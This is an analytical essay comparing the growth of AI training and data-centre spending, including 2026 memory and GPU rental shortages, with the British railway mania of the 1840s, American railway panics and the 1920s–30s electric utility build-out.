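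Doubling both model size and training data quadruples training compute but raises quality, as the paper measures it, by only about 23%. Customers pay more for better models, and the result depends on how much more. At one extreme, the price rises in proportion to quality. In the paper's default case, each doubling of quality adds the same amount to the price.

Cheaper hardware and better training methods both make a larger training budget worthwhile. Hao and Merrill calculate upper limits on how fast the most profitable budget can grow, using Epoch AI's estimates that hardware improves 1.37-fold a year and training methods threefold.

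| | Price rises in proportion to quality | Each doubling adds the same amount |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware keeps improving | 7.59× a year | 4.11× a year |
| Hardware stops improving | 4.66× a year | 3× a year |

They compare these limits with the fivefold yearly growth in training compute and conclude that developers are overspending in the default case, and in every case if hardware stops improving.

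However, the comparison mixes units, because the limits apply to dollars and the fivefold rate to FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have grown about 3.5 times a year, which is below both limits as long as hardware keeps improving. If hardware stopped improving, fivefold growth in compute would need fivefold growth in budgets, which is above both limits. The paper's conclusion about stalled hardware therefore holds if compute is expected to keep growing at its present pace. The first column also looks slightly too low, since the paper's formula and inputs give about 8.6 and 4.8, but this doesn't change the conclusion.

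OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon, because the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year and the value of more intelligence rises faster than exponentially. Hao and Merrill reply that exponentially growing budgets can be profitable in their model if hardware or training methods also keep improving exponentially and developers don't run out of data. If data runs out, better hardware lowers the best budget, because the developer can train the same model for less. The researcher Tim Dettmers expects hardware progress to stall at physical limits. If it does, the model supports his view that scaling would become unprofitable.

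The model excludes two possibilities that could justify larger budgets. Prices could rise faster than quality, and better AI models could speed up research on hardware and training methods. It also assumes a single developer, whereas competition can give each developer a reason to spend more than the model's optimum for years.

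## Do construction times and scarce chips slow the growth?

Companies that can raise the money still have to wait for others to build chips, data centres and power plants. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that these waits, called lead times, grow longer as projects get bigger and would soon slow the growth of AI computing.

### The lead-time argument

Investors could in theory pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once, but nobody knows what it would earn. The second phase of xAI's Colossus needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a system a thousand times as large would cost at least $10 trillion. Epoch AI therefore expected investors to scale up roughly tenfold at a time and see what the resulting products earned before deciding whether to pay for more.

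Larger steps also take longer to carry out. Epoch AI estimated the lead time from planning a new AI model to releasing it.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
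| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investment rises about 10,000-fold from the top of the table to the bottom, and lead time rises by 4 to 5 years, or roughly a year for each tenfold increase in investment.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion in

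ln(1,000 ÷ 15) ÷ ln 2.2 = 4.20 ÷ 0.79 = 5.3 years

or around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times, Epoch AI moved the date to around 2035.

Longer lead times add up to a delay of about five years if the company has to see results before each new expansion, even though the lead time at $1 trillion is only about 1.8 years longer than at $15 billion. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 5.3 steps of 2.2-fold each, and the extra lead time averages about 0.9 years per step, so the company loses about 4.9 years in total. If it instead ordered each expansion before the previous one was finished, the delays would overlap, and it would reach $1 trillion only 1.8 years late. Most of the predicted slowdown therefore depends on investors waiting for results.

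Epoch AI acknowledged that better benchmarks, or a measured relationship between compute and economic value, might make it possible to judge a model's prospects without waiting for its release. Builders can also work faster. xAI finished the first Colossus in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money. But Epoch AI thought it might have missed some bottlenecks, such as training enough construction workers.

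It also said that lead times might grow by only four months, not eight, for each tenfold increase in compute. Both figures are less than the one year used in its main argument. By the calculation above, eight months would delay the trillion-dollar cluster by about 3.2 years, and four months by about 1.6.

The argument applies to a developer's total compute, so Epoch AI expected the largest training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years as developers gave them a larger share of that total.

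### What happened after 2025

OpenAI's spending sped up. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI describes as triple the 2025 figure. Its spending would have roughly doubled if lead times had slowed OpenAI as predicted.

The power capacity of the data centres OpenAI rents also tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 GW, capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, a little slower than before.

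These are plans, and OpenAI is an imperfect test because it rents most of its compute. It can grow by taking over capacity that cloud companies began building years earlier for any paying customer. Lead times limit the industry as a whole more directly than they limit OpenAI.

The industry's growth did slow, but mostly before Epoch AI made its argument. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived during the rush of demand created by ChatGPT. Since 2024, Epoch AI has measured growth of 2.5-fold a year.

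At least one chipmaker was still speeding up its shipments in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching the equivalent of 2 million H100s. That is a tenth of the computing power all chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. A single quarter can be unusual, though.

Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years to build, within the range it expected in 2025 for very large data centres. The sites it has tracked took, or were due to take, between 1 and 3.6 years. These times start when satellite images or permits show that work on the land has begun, so the full lead time, which includes planning, raising money and finding a power supply, is longer.

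Some sites have been late and others look early. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* listed four sites due to reach about 1 GW between February and July 2026, yet in November its dashboard still described the largest data centres as "approaching a gigawatt". In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion, a site of more than 1.5 GW, in late 2029 or 2030. It now expects Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about two and a half times the capacity of today's largest site. The two dates may refer to different stages of the project, but they don't suggest that lead times are lengthening.

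### Late deliveries in 2026

The clearest delays came from companies that rent out GPUs. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, below its $50 billion forecast. CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reports that Microsoft's head of investor relations attributed the shortfall to late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said some of that capacity would now arrive in the first half of 2027, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026).

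Nebius, which supplies Microsoft, reported a similar problem. Asianet Newsable (2026) reports that some capacity Nebius expected from other firms had been delayed to the first half of 2027. Nebius pushed back its target of $7 billion in annualized revenue from December to February. The contracts remained in place.

Delays like these reduce the amount of computing power more than its growth rate, which falls only while the delays are getting longer. If every delivery in the industry slipped by two months while computing power was growing 2.5-fold a year, buyers would have about 14% less at any given date, but their computing power would grow as fast as before.

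CoreWeave, another GPU rental company, raised the lower end of its 2026 spending forecast from $35 billion to $37 billion because it expected to install equipment sooner than planned, according to RTTNews' *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026). CoreWeave (2026) said its active power had doubled since January to more than 1.7 GW. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* names electricity shortages and local opposition as possible causes of the delays elsewhere, but neither Microsoft nor Nebius blamed them in these announcements.

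### When more money buys little more compute

Suppose memory accounts for $20 of a $100 server's cost. If memory prices triple, the same server costs $140. A company that increases its budget by 40% then gets no additional FLOP, and memory's share of its spending rises from 20% to 43%.

Memory prices roughly tripled in 2026. The research firm TrendForce estimated that contract prices for DRAM rose about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, and would rise another 20% in the fourth, according to ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026). Together, these increases multiply the price by three. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) forecasts a smaller fourth-quarter rise of 10% to 15% for ordinary DRAM, which excludes the special memory in AI chips, and a rise of 15% to 20% for the flash memory that stores data.

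In TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), the firm estimated that memory would take 47% of the capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total spending rose 50%. Spending on everything except memory would then change by a factor of

1.5 × (1 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.47) = 0.91

so the companies would spend half as much again in total but 9% less on processors, networks and buildings. If what they bought with that money improved at the recent rate for AI chips, 1.49-fold a year, their purchases of compute would grow only about 35%. If memory's share had stayed the same, they would have grown 2.2-fold.

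The forecast may well be too high. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports that the brokerage Jefferies assumed memory would take 30% of spending in 2026. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that TrendForce has since forecast that nine cloud companies will spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. If memory took 68% of that, they would have to spend about $1 trillion on it that year.

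Scarcity also changes chip design. According to ITHome, Nvidia is considering cutting the memory stacked beside each of its planned Rubin Ultra processors from 12 layers to 8. Each chip would have a third less memory, so the same supply could equip 50% more chips. Total FLOP would go up, but chips with less memory are worse for some kinds of AI work.

Rents also rose, though reported increases vary. Tunguz (2026) reported in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rented for $4.08 an hour in April, up 48% in 60 days. CoreWeave said that rents for its older chips rose 30% to 50% in the third quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026).

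Advertised prices give a calmer picture for older chips. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks 17 models at 75 providers.

| Chips | Median price per hour, October 2024 | Median price per hour, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Released in 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| Released 2020–2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Older | $1.77 | $1.06 |

Part of the rise in the top row comes from the addition of better chips, such as Nvidia's B300, to the listings. The small rise in the middle row is harder to reconcile with CoreWeave's figures. Advertised prices include many small providers, and the mix of providers changes from month to month, while CoreWeave's figures cover only its own business.

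If rents rise by the 30% that Epoch AI estimated in May, a developer that triples its spending can rent only about 2.3 times as many hours on the same type of chip. Developers that signed long contracts earlier avoid some of the increase.

### Shortages that end and limits that grow

A shortage of memory or chips should end once manufacturers have built enough factories, as the solar industry's silicon shortage did. TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise more slowly through 2027, by 5% to 10% in the first quarter and by at most 5% in each of the last two quarters, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At the midpoints of these forecasts, the average price in 2027 would still be nearly 60% higher than in 2026, because 2027 would start from the high prices reached by the end of 2026.

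This shortage could last longer than the solar one. Jefferies notes that only three large DRAM makers remain, down from 12 before 2012, and that AI companies have signed supply agreements of three to five years with them. Memory makers can therefore expand to match firm orders instead of overbuilding and crashing prices, as they often did before. UDN's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%* (2026) adds that packaging, testing and component supplies also limit output. Some long-term contracts cap prices, so buyers may not pay part of the increase until they sign new ones.

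Electricity is a temporary limit at today's scale but could become a lasting one if demand keeps growing. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of US generating capacity and 2.5% of China's, but about 25% of Japan's, 50% of France's and 90% of the UK's. If US demand then doubled every year, it would reach 40% of the country's current capacity by late 2030. At that level, companies could no longer rely on finding spare power and would have to help rebuild the grid.

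Similarly, a new chip factory can relieve this year's shortage, but a company that wants ten times as much compute needs several more, and each takes years to build. Lead times matter most for limits that return at every larger scale, as this one does.

### How a shortage can prolong a boom

Suppose AI companies want 300 units of new capacity. If suppliers could deliver everything within two years, spending would surge and then collapse. If suppliers can deliver only 60 units a year, the same purchases take five years, so spending peaks lower and lasts longer, and AI revenue has more time to grow before the last units arrive. Tunguz cites a Bank of America projection that demand will exceed supply through 2029.

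Shortages also help to pay for the build-out. Customers who fear being left without chips pay in advance, which reduces how much the builder has to borrow. Nebius says that prepayments on deals signed in the third quarter covered more than the cost of the equipment, compared with 50–60% in the previous quarter. It plans to spend $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027 and expects customer prepayments and loans backed by customer contracts to cover 75–85% of that. High rents for old chips also reassure lenders, because they make the chips better security for a loan.

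But customers who can't get enough chips may order more than they need, or from several suppliers at once, and cancel when supply improves. Outsiders can't easily separate such orders from real demand while the shortage lasts. Capacity that companies ordered at the peak would then arrive after demand had weakened, and longer lead times would increase the amount.

Delays are also dangerous for companies that have borrowed to build. CoreWeave has about $47 billion of debt, and its third-quarter interest costs were $846 million, four times its operating income. A late data centre earns nothing while interest accrues, so some builders could fail even if demand for AI computing never fell.

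## What happened in the railway investment booms?

Railways, like data centres, take years to build, so investors had to pay long before any revenue arrived. In Britain, spending on railway construction peaked in 1847, two years after share prices did. Railway investment that year was 7.3% of GDP, and private individuals supplied almost all of the money.

### How the 1830s encouraged investors

The first modern passenger railway, the Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830 and paid dividends of 9% to 10% a year from 1835. Promoters launched dozens of other lines in the mid-1830s, share prices crashed in 1837, and construction cost about twice what engineers had estimated. But the finished lines earned money, and *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the boom as wildly speculative yet profitable for investors. Between 1833 and 1843 the British network grew from 208 miles to 2,044.

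In 1843 many people thought England's railway network was nearly complete. That September The Economist reported that most of the country's great lines already existed. A few years later, investors who remembered the 1830s had a reason to ignore warnings, because the pessimists of that decade had been wrong.

### The flood of bills

A railway company needed an act of Parliament to force landowners to sell. Promoters had to file their plans by 30 November for the next year's session. Good harvests from 1842 to 1844 and low interest rates left savers looking for better returns than government bonds offered, and the dividends of established railways were rising.

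Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, count 63 railway applications to Parliament in 1843, 199 in 1844 and another 562 by the end of 1845. In November 1845 The Times published a list of 1,263 new projects that together needed £563 million, slightly more than Britain's GDP that year. Most of these projects never reached Parliament.

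The table uses figures that Odlyzko (2010) compiled from modern historians in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*. Nobody measured GDP in the 1840s, so investors could not have known the figures in the fourth column.

| Year | Miles authorised | Railway investment (£ million) | Share of GDP | Miles in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 4.8 | 1.0% | 2,044 |
| 1844 | 805 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 2,148 |
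| 1845 | 2,700 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 2,441 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 3,036 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 3,945 |
| 1848 | 371 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 5,345 |
| 1849 | – | 24.8 | 4.2% | 6,032 |
| 1850 | 8 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 6,621 |

Investors needed little money to start because they paid for shares in instalments. A subscriber usually put down 10% of the face value and promised to pay the rest when the company made "calls" for construction money. For example, someone who paid £5 for a £50 share still owed £45. If investors came to expect the fully paid share to be worth £55, the part-paid share would be worth about £10, double what the buyer had paid, but if they expected £45, it would be worth nothing. A saver with £100 could subscribe for £1,000 of shares and would then owe £900 in calls.

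Campbell (2013) argues in *Deriving the railway mania* that this leverage amplified the boom and let many schemes raise money at once, and that the later calls on shareholders pulled prices down.

### Falling prices and rising construction

Share prices peaked in the summer of 1845. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, built a weekly index of the railways that were already operating in 1843. It rose 72% between January 1843 and 8 August 1845, then fell 18% by the end of November. In those months potato blight and a poor harvest hit the economy, and the Bank of England raised its interest rate from 2.5% to 3.5%. The index stayed roughly level through 1846, fell steadily from January 1847, and ended 1850 27% below its starting level.

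Construction was only beginning when share prices started to fall. Companies usually took about a year to start work after Parliament approved a line and several more to finish it, so the approvals of 1845 and 1846 led to the spending of 1847 and 1848. Odlyzko estimates that there were about twice as many railway labourers in 1847 as soldiers in the British Army.

Shareholders kept paying for railways after they had lost their enthusiasm because an unfinished line earns nothing. Suppose a line will cost £1 million and earn £30,000 a year, a poor return of 3%. Once the company has spent £600,000, finishing the line costs another £400,000 and earns a 7.5% return on that remaining amount. In 1850, with shares near their lowest, companies still invested almost three times as much as in 1843.

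The worst financial panic came in the autumn of 1847. Britain had been sending gold abroad to pay for imported grain, many merchants had failed, and The Times described a battle "of life or death between railways and trade". The government ended the panic by letting the Bank of England exceed the legal limit on issuing banknotes and lend more. Railway spending fell by only a quarter in 1848.

Dividends fell later than share prices. The established lines paid an average of 4.4% of face value at the start of 1843, 7.3% in July 1847 and 2.9% at the end of 1850. Some of this delay came from accounting. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko 2012) gives a simplified example of a company with 100 miles open and 200 under construction. Once 250 miles were open, the company counted the revenue from all of them but paid dividends only on the capital raised for 150, because shares issued for a new branch received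 no dividends until the whole branch opened.

In 1849 shareholders learned that George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, had falsified accounts and stolen from his companies. Odlyzko doesn't think fraud caused the losses, because honest and well-run companies suffered too. They had all built or bought new lines that earned little. A shareholders' committee at the York and North Midland, one of Hudson's railways, calculated that lines Parliament had authorised before 1845 earned 7.65% after interest, those from 1845 earned 4.15%, and those from 1846 earned 0.07%. The company's shares, some of which the novelist Charlotte Brontë owned, originally cost £50, rose to £120 and fell to £20 by the end of 1849.

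Campbell's figures also allow for dividends. An investor who held the established railways from 1843 to 1850 and reinvested the dividends gained about 7% over the eight years. The same investor would have gained 57% on the non-railway shares in his sample, mainly banks, insurers, canals and docks.

### What the traffic forecasts assumed

Promoters hired "traffic takers" to forecast revenue for Parliament, using a method that dated from 1832. Observers stood at points along the road day and night for two weeks and counted stagecoaches, allowing about ten passengers for a four-horse coach and eight for a two-horse coach. The traffic taker doubled the number of passengers, assuming that a railway would create new travel, and multiplied by an expected fare of about two old pence a mile (240 pence made a pound). He assumed that existing road freight would move to the railway without growing. The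 forecast included no further growth after the initial jump.

Odlyzko took the forecasts made in 1836 for six railways, which a historian had matched with their results in 1843, and added them together.

| | Forecast, 1836 | Result, 1843 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | £5.69 million | £11.60 million |
| Yearly revenue | £1.05 million | £0.84 million |
| Yearly profit | £0.59 million | £0.52 million |
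| Return on capital | 10.3% | 4.5% |

Revenue per mile across the industry rose 13.5% in the two years to 1845, by which time the revenue forecasts were nearly right, but by luck. The Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway carried 50% more passengers than forecast, but they paid 35% less per mile and travelled 20% less far. Together, these errors left revenue at 79% of the forecast in early 1843, and growth in traffic closed the gap within two years.

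During the Mania, supporters and critics of the railways alike repeated that traffic had exceeded "the most sanguine expectations". This was true of passenger numbers but not of passenger revenue, which the public overlooked. Investors therefore treated the official forecasts as cautious. The forecast return on the lines that Parliament authorised in 1845 was 7%, but many shareholders hoped for 10%.

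The table uses Odlyzko's figures for a rough comparison of what promoters promised for a mile of new railway with what its owners got. The second column uses the midpoint of his £1,000 to £1,500 revenue range. The cost comes from the change in the industry's total cost between 1844 and 1851.

| Per mile of new line | Promised | Result, about 1850 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | £20,000 | £34,800 |
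| Yearly revenue | £2,280 | £1,250 |
| Running costs, share of revenue | 39% | 50% |
| Yearly profit | £1,390 | £625 |
| Return on capital | 7.0% | 1.8% |

No single error was enormous, but their effects multiplied. The promised 7% return left little room for mistakes. In the 1830s promoters had typically promised 10% to 15%, so investors could earn half of that and still do tolerably well.

The cost overruns should have surprised nobody, since costs in the 1830s had also come to about twice the engineers' estimates. The revenue shortfall was new. Each forecast covered only one line, so when several companies planned competing routes, each counted the same coach passengers as its own.

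### A ceiling that investors could have calculated

Adding up the whole industry would have exposed the double counting. The government taxed stagecoaches by capacity, so it knew roughly how much people travelled. George Porter, a statistician, had published an estimate of 358 million passenger-miles for 1834. If railways replaced every coach, doubled the traffic and charged two pence a mile, they would take

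358 million × 2 × 2 pence ÷ 240 = £6 million a year

from passengers. Freight brought in 56 pence for every 100 pence from passengers in 1845, which adds about £3 million. Odlyzko therefore puts the most that the traffic takers' own method could justify at about £9 million a year. But the forecasts for the lines authorised from 1844 to 1846, together with the existing network, implied at least £24 million. To pay 10% on the £200 million to £400 million that people expected to invest by 1850, the industry would have needed £30 million to £60 million.

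Actual revenue in 1851 was £14.4 million, well above the £9 million ceiling. The method did not account for economic growth, and freight brought in more than twice what it allowed. Still, the ceiling was much closer to actual revenue than investors' hopes were.

At least one writer published a similar warning in time. In October 1846 Dionysius Lardner, a well-known writer on science, calculated in the *Edinburgh Review* that 9,000 miles of railway would need £27 million a year to earn even 5%, and that passenger numbers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million. He spent about 200 words of a 25,000-word article on this point and didn't tell investors to sell.

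Most critics worried about how Britain would pay for construction. On 1 July 1845 The Times asked where the money would come from. Supporters had a good answer, since Britain had spent more than £100 million a year fighting Napoleon with a smaller economy. Investors did find most of the money, and the critics' argument had given them no reason to doubt what the lines would earn.

James Morrison, a member of Parliament who wanted lower fares, wrote in 1846 that railways might absorb £560 million and earn £28 million a year within 20 or 30 years. The capital reached that level in 1872 and the profit in 1875. Investors of the time also expected to earn such sums, but within about five years.

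### Could investors have known better?

Odlyzko argues that by the middle of 1846 anyone with a little scepticism could have shown that average returns would disappoint, and that investors ignored the information for years. He calls this a collective hallucination and a clear failure of market efficiency. His evidence is mostly newspapers, pamphlets, parliamentary hearings and company reports that people read at the time, together with historians' figures for the industry.

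Campbell uses share prices instead. He collected weekly prices from the *Railway Times* and dividends from an official stockbrokers' list, for 39 railways that already existed and for the 22 largest other companies. For each of 417 weeks, he tested whether the railways were expensive relative to the dividends they paid, and found them significantly overpriced in 80. Because a high price can make sense if dividends are about to rise, he then allowed for dividend growth. When he included growth over the following two years, the railways were no longer overpriced. When he included six years of growth, they were overpriced in 41 weeks. He concludes that investors predicted the next two years well but later years badly, and that they acted rationally on these short-sighted expectations.

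His method uses the dividends that companies later paid as a stand-in for what investors expected, which assumes that investors predicted them well. His main sample also leaves out the new lines, which absorbed much of the money and paid no dividends during the boom. For those he could only compare share prices with the capital that shareholders would have put in. By that measure, shares in the new lines were cheaper than shares in the established ones.

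Campbell and Turner studied who the investors were, using the subscriber lists that Parliament printed in 1845 and 1846, which give names, occupations and sums. Women and clergymen, stereotyped as naive investors, supplied 1.2% of the capital. Merchants supplied 30.7%, and gentlemen, nobles and officers 34.3%. The top 4% of subscribers supplied half of it. Of the subscribers who lived in Scotland, 31% also owned bank shares, which means many of them were not new to the stock market.

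These lists are weaker evidence of who lost money, because the 1846 list covers only people who subscribed £2,000 or more, and both record the first subscribers, many of whom may have sold early. Campbell and Turner therefore also traced the shareholders of one established company, the Great Western Railway, in 1843, 1845 and 1848. More of them lost than gained. Women and inexperienced investors were more likely to lose, while merchants and other business people were more likely to have sold in time. Inexperienced investors in this company were more likely to be holding shares when prices fell, although inexperienced people did not finance most of the boom.

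A third explanation is that wealthy Londoners, with help from the government, used misleading accounts to swindle the provincial middle classes. *The railway mania of 1845‐1847* (2003) attributes this view to a scholar named Bryer. Campbell and Turner's results count against it, because members of the committees that promoted new railways invested a great deal of their own money and did no better than other investors.

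The first two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Investors who looked two years ahead in 1845 would not have accounted for most of the new lines, which opened from 1847 onwards. A merchant could also judge one local railway sensibly without adding up the traffic for all of them.

Campbell and Odlyzko mainly disagree about whether the long-run figures were available in time. Campbell stresses that nobody could foresee the harvest failures or the depth of the slump. Odlyzko replies with a calculation that does not depend on foreseeing either. He concedes that his case is weaker for mid-1845, when prices peaked, because Parliament had not yet approved the 4,538 miles of 1846. His argument is strongest for the period after those approvals. Established railway shares were still only about a fifth below their peak at the end of 1846, and they lost almost half of their remaining value over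 the next four years.

### The American panics of 1873 and 1893

American railways went through two similar cycles. After the Civil War the network doubled, from about 35,000 miles in 1865 to about 70,000 in 1873. In September of that year Jay Cooke & Company, a bank that could not sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway, failed and set off a panic. By one widely repeated count, 89 of the country's 364 railway companies went bankrupt. Builders laid more than 7,000 miles of track in 1871 but fewer than 2,000 in 1875, and they did not pass the 1871 figure until 1881.

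Railroad companies in the United States built about 70,000 miles of track in the 1880s, including nearly 13,000 in 1887 alone. By 1892, annual construction had dropped to roughly a third of the 1887 total. The Philadelphia and Reading Railroad failed in February 1893, and a general panic followed. By the middle of 1894, courts had put companies with more than a fifth of the country's track into receivership, in which a court-appointed manager keeps a bankrupt business running. New construction fell below 2,000 miles in 1895. It recovered to about 6,000 miles a year in the early 1900s but never came near the 1887 record.

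Railway construction took about a decade to pass its pre-panic level after the panic of 1873, and it never did after the panic of 1893. Much of the West still had no railway in 1873, but by 1893 most places that could support a line had one.

### Networks that outlasted their owners

The British network more than tripled between 1843 and 1850. The industry's revenue rose every year from 1843 to 1857, even during the panic and the collapse in dividends. Freight revenue grew fastest, from £1.4 million in 1843 to £6.2 million in 1850 and £14.2 million in 1860. According to Odlyzko's *The railway mania of the 1860s* (2022), another boom in that decade added about as many miles as the first, but this time promoters relied on opaque accounts and new kinds of financing.

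The network was wasteful, with rival companies duplicating each other's routes. Odlyzko (2016) nevertheless thinks central planning in the 1840s would probably have produced something worse, because few people at the time understood that the economy would keep growing, and the planners probably wouldn't have understood it either.

Railways did not get cheaper to build. The network tripled between 1844 and 1851, which is 1.6 doublings. If costs had fallen with each doubling as fast as they have for solar panels, a mile would have cost about a third less by the end. By Odlyzko's figures, the average cost stayed at about £35,000 a mile, even though wholesale prices were more than a tenth lower in the late 1840s than when companies built the first lines. Labourers did almost all the work by hand, land was expensive, and British companies built to high standards.

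Rail travel got cheaper, but much of the fall in price came before the crash. Companies cut fares widely in the early 1840s. Between 1843 and 1846, third-class traffic on the ten largest railways nearly tripled while first-class traffic grew by a third, and passenger revenue rose only 41%. Passengers paid about 1.8 pence a mile on average in 1845, compared with the two pence promoters had assumed a decade earlier. Odlyzko attributes the lower average fares after the crash largely to more people travelling third class, so part of the decline came from passengers buying a cheaper service.

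American freight shows a longer decline. Railways charged an average of about 1.9 cents to carry a ton one mile in 1870, 0.9 cents in 1890 and 0.7 cents in 1900. The fall from 1870 to 1890, a period that includes the first panic, overstates the progress because wholesale prices also dropped by about two fifths. Wholesale prices were about the same in 1900 as in 1890, so general deflation doesn't explain the further fall of more than a fifth in freight charges across the second panic. Steel rails and heavier trains lowered the cost of moving goods. Creditors also wrote off some of the debts of bankrupt companies, and competition between parallel lines pushed charges down further, so part of the saving to shippers came at the expense of the people who had paid for the track.

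## What happened in the electricity and telecommunications booms?

American electricity companies cut construction spending by four fifths between 1930 and 1933, a steeper fall than in British railway building after 1847. Yet electric power kept getting cheaper for almost four more decades, until the steam plants that produced most of it neared their limits.

### From evening lighting to a national industry

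Thomas Edison opened the first commercial power station, in New York, in 1882. Early stations mostly sold lighting, so their machinery stood idle for much of the day. *Electric Light and Power* (Gould, 1946) uses census returns to trace the industry's growth. Output rose tenfold between 1902 and 1917, while average revenue per kilowatt-hour (the energy a one-kilowatt machine uses in an hour) fell from 3.36 cents to 1.97 cents, or about 3.5% a year.

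Part of that fall came from a shift in sales toward factories and street railways, which bought more power at lower rates. Lighting's share of revenue fell from 85% in 1902 to 61% in 1917. Rates still differed widely in 1937, when homes in towns paid 4.32 cents and large industrial users paid 1.14 cents. The early figures are rough because many stations had no meters and estimated their output.

Utilities wanted industrial customers because they couldn't store electricity and had to build enough generating capacity for the busiest hour. A factory that ran its motors by day helped pay for machinery that would otherwise have stood idle until evening. Samuel Insull, the president of Chicago's Commonwealth Edison, merged small utilities into one large system so that he could keep big steam turbines busy (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Larger turbines cost less per unit of power.

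Construction spending rose from $437 million in 1920 to more than $800 million in 1924, then stayed between about $750 million and $870 million until 1930. At its peak it was only about 1.2% of national income. The table's figures come from *Regularization of Business Investment in the Electric Utility Industry* (Morehouse, 1954). The revenue column covers only investor-owned companies, while the spending columns also include municipal and cooperative utilities.

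| Year | Construction spending ($ million) | Of which power stations ($ million) | Revenue ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 779 | 230 | 1,567 |
| 1929 | 811 | 260 | 1,817 |
| 1930 | 872 | 294 | 1,894 |
| 1931 | 542 | 161 | 1,874 |
| 1932 | 281 | 53 | 1,713 |
| 1933 | 164 | 25 | 1,640 |
| 1937 | 554 | 127 | 2,031 |
| 1940 | 640 | 207 | 2,277 |

### Holding companies and Insull's collapse

By Morehouse's estimate, a utility needs $3 to $7 of plant for each dollar of yearly revenue, so it can't pay for rapid growth out of its own profits. Much of the outside money came through holding companies, which own shares in other companies. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, credit holding companies with directing investment into regional networks that generated power more cheaply than scattered local stations.

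They also multiplied the effect of a bad year. Suppose a utility has $100 million of plant that earns $8 million a year. It has raised $50 million from bonds at 5%, $25 million from preferred shares that pay a fixed 6%, and $25 million from ordinary shares. A holding company buys all the ordinary shares and raises the money for them in the same proportions and at the same rates. Between 1930 and 1934 the income of investor-owned utilities, before interest, fell 22%, which would have had this effect:

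| Yearly income ($ million) | Before | After a 22% fall | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility, before interest | 8.0 | 6.2 | −22% |
| Left for the utility's ordinary shares | 4.0 | 2.2 | −44% |
| Left for the holding company's ordinary shares | 3.0 | 1.2 | −59% |

Real holding company groups often had several more layers. Insull's largest holding company, Middle West Utilities, went into receivership in April 1932 when it could not refinance its loans, and hundreds of thousands of small investors lost money. Insull left for Europe, came back under arrest and was acquitted in 1934. His main operating companies in Chicago stayed in business because people kept paying their electricity bills.

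### Why construction stopped

Electric companies initially kept building after the stock market crash of October 1929. In early 1930, President Hoover (1930) announced that they planned $865 million of construction that year, and they spent slightly more. For 1931, a newspaper item, *$700,000,00 To Be Spent During 1931* (1931), cited official estimates of about $700 million, but the industry spent $542 million.

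The investor-owned companies' revenue fell 13% between 1930 and 1933, while their construction spending fell 81%. The need for new plant depends on growth in sales rather than their level. Between 1926 and 1929 these companies added about $400 million to their yearly revenue and spent $2.1 billion on construction, or just over $5 for each extra dollar of yearly revenue. When revenue stopped growing in 1931, most of the reason to build disappeared. In 1933 they spent $148 million on construction, less than the $166 million they charged for depreciation, although they still made a profit of $404 million.

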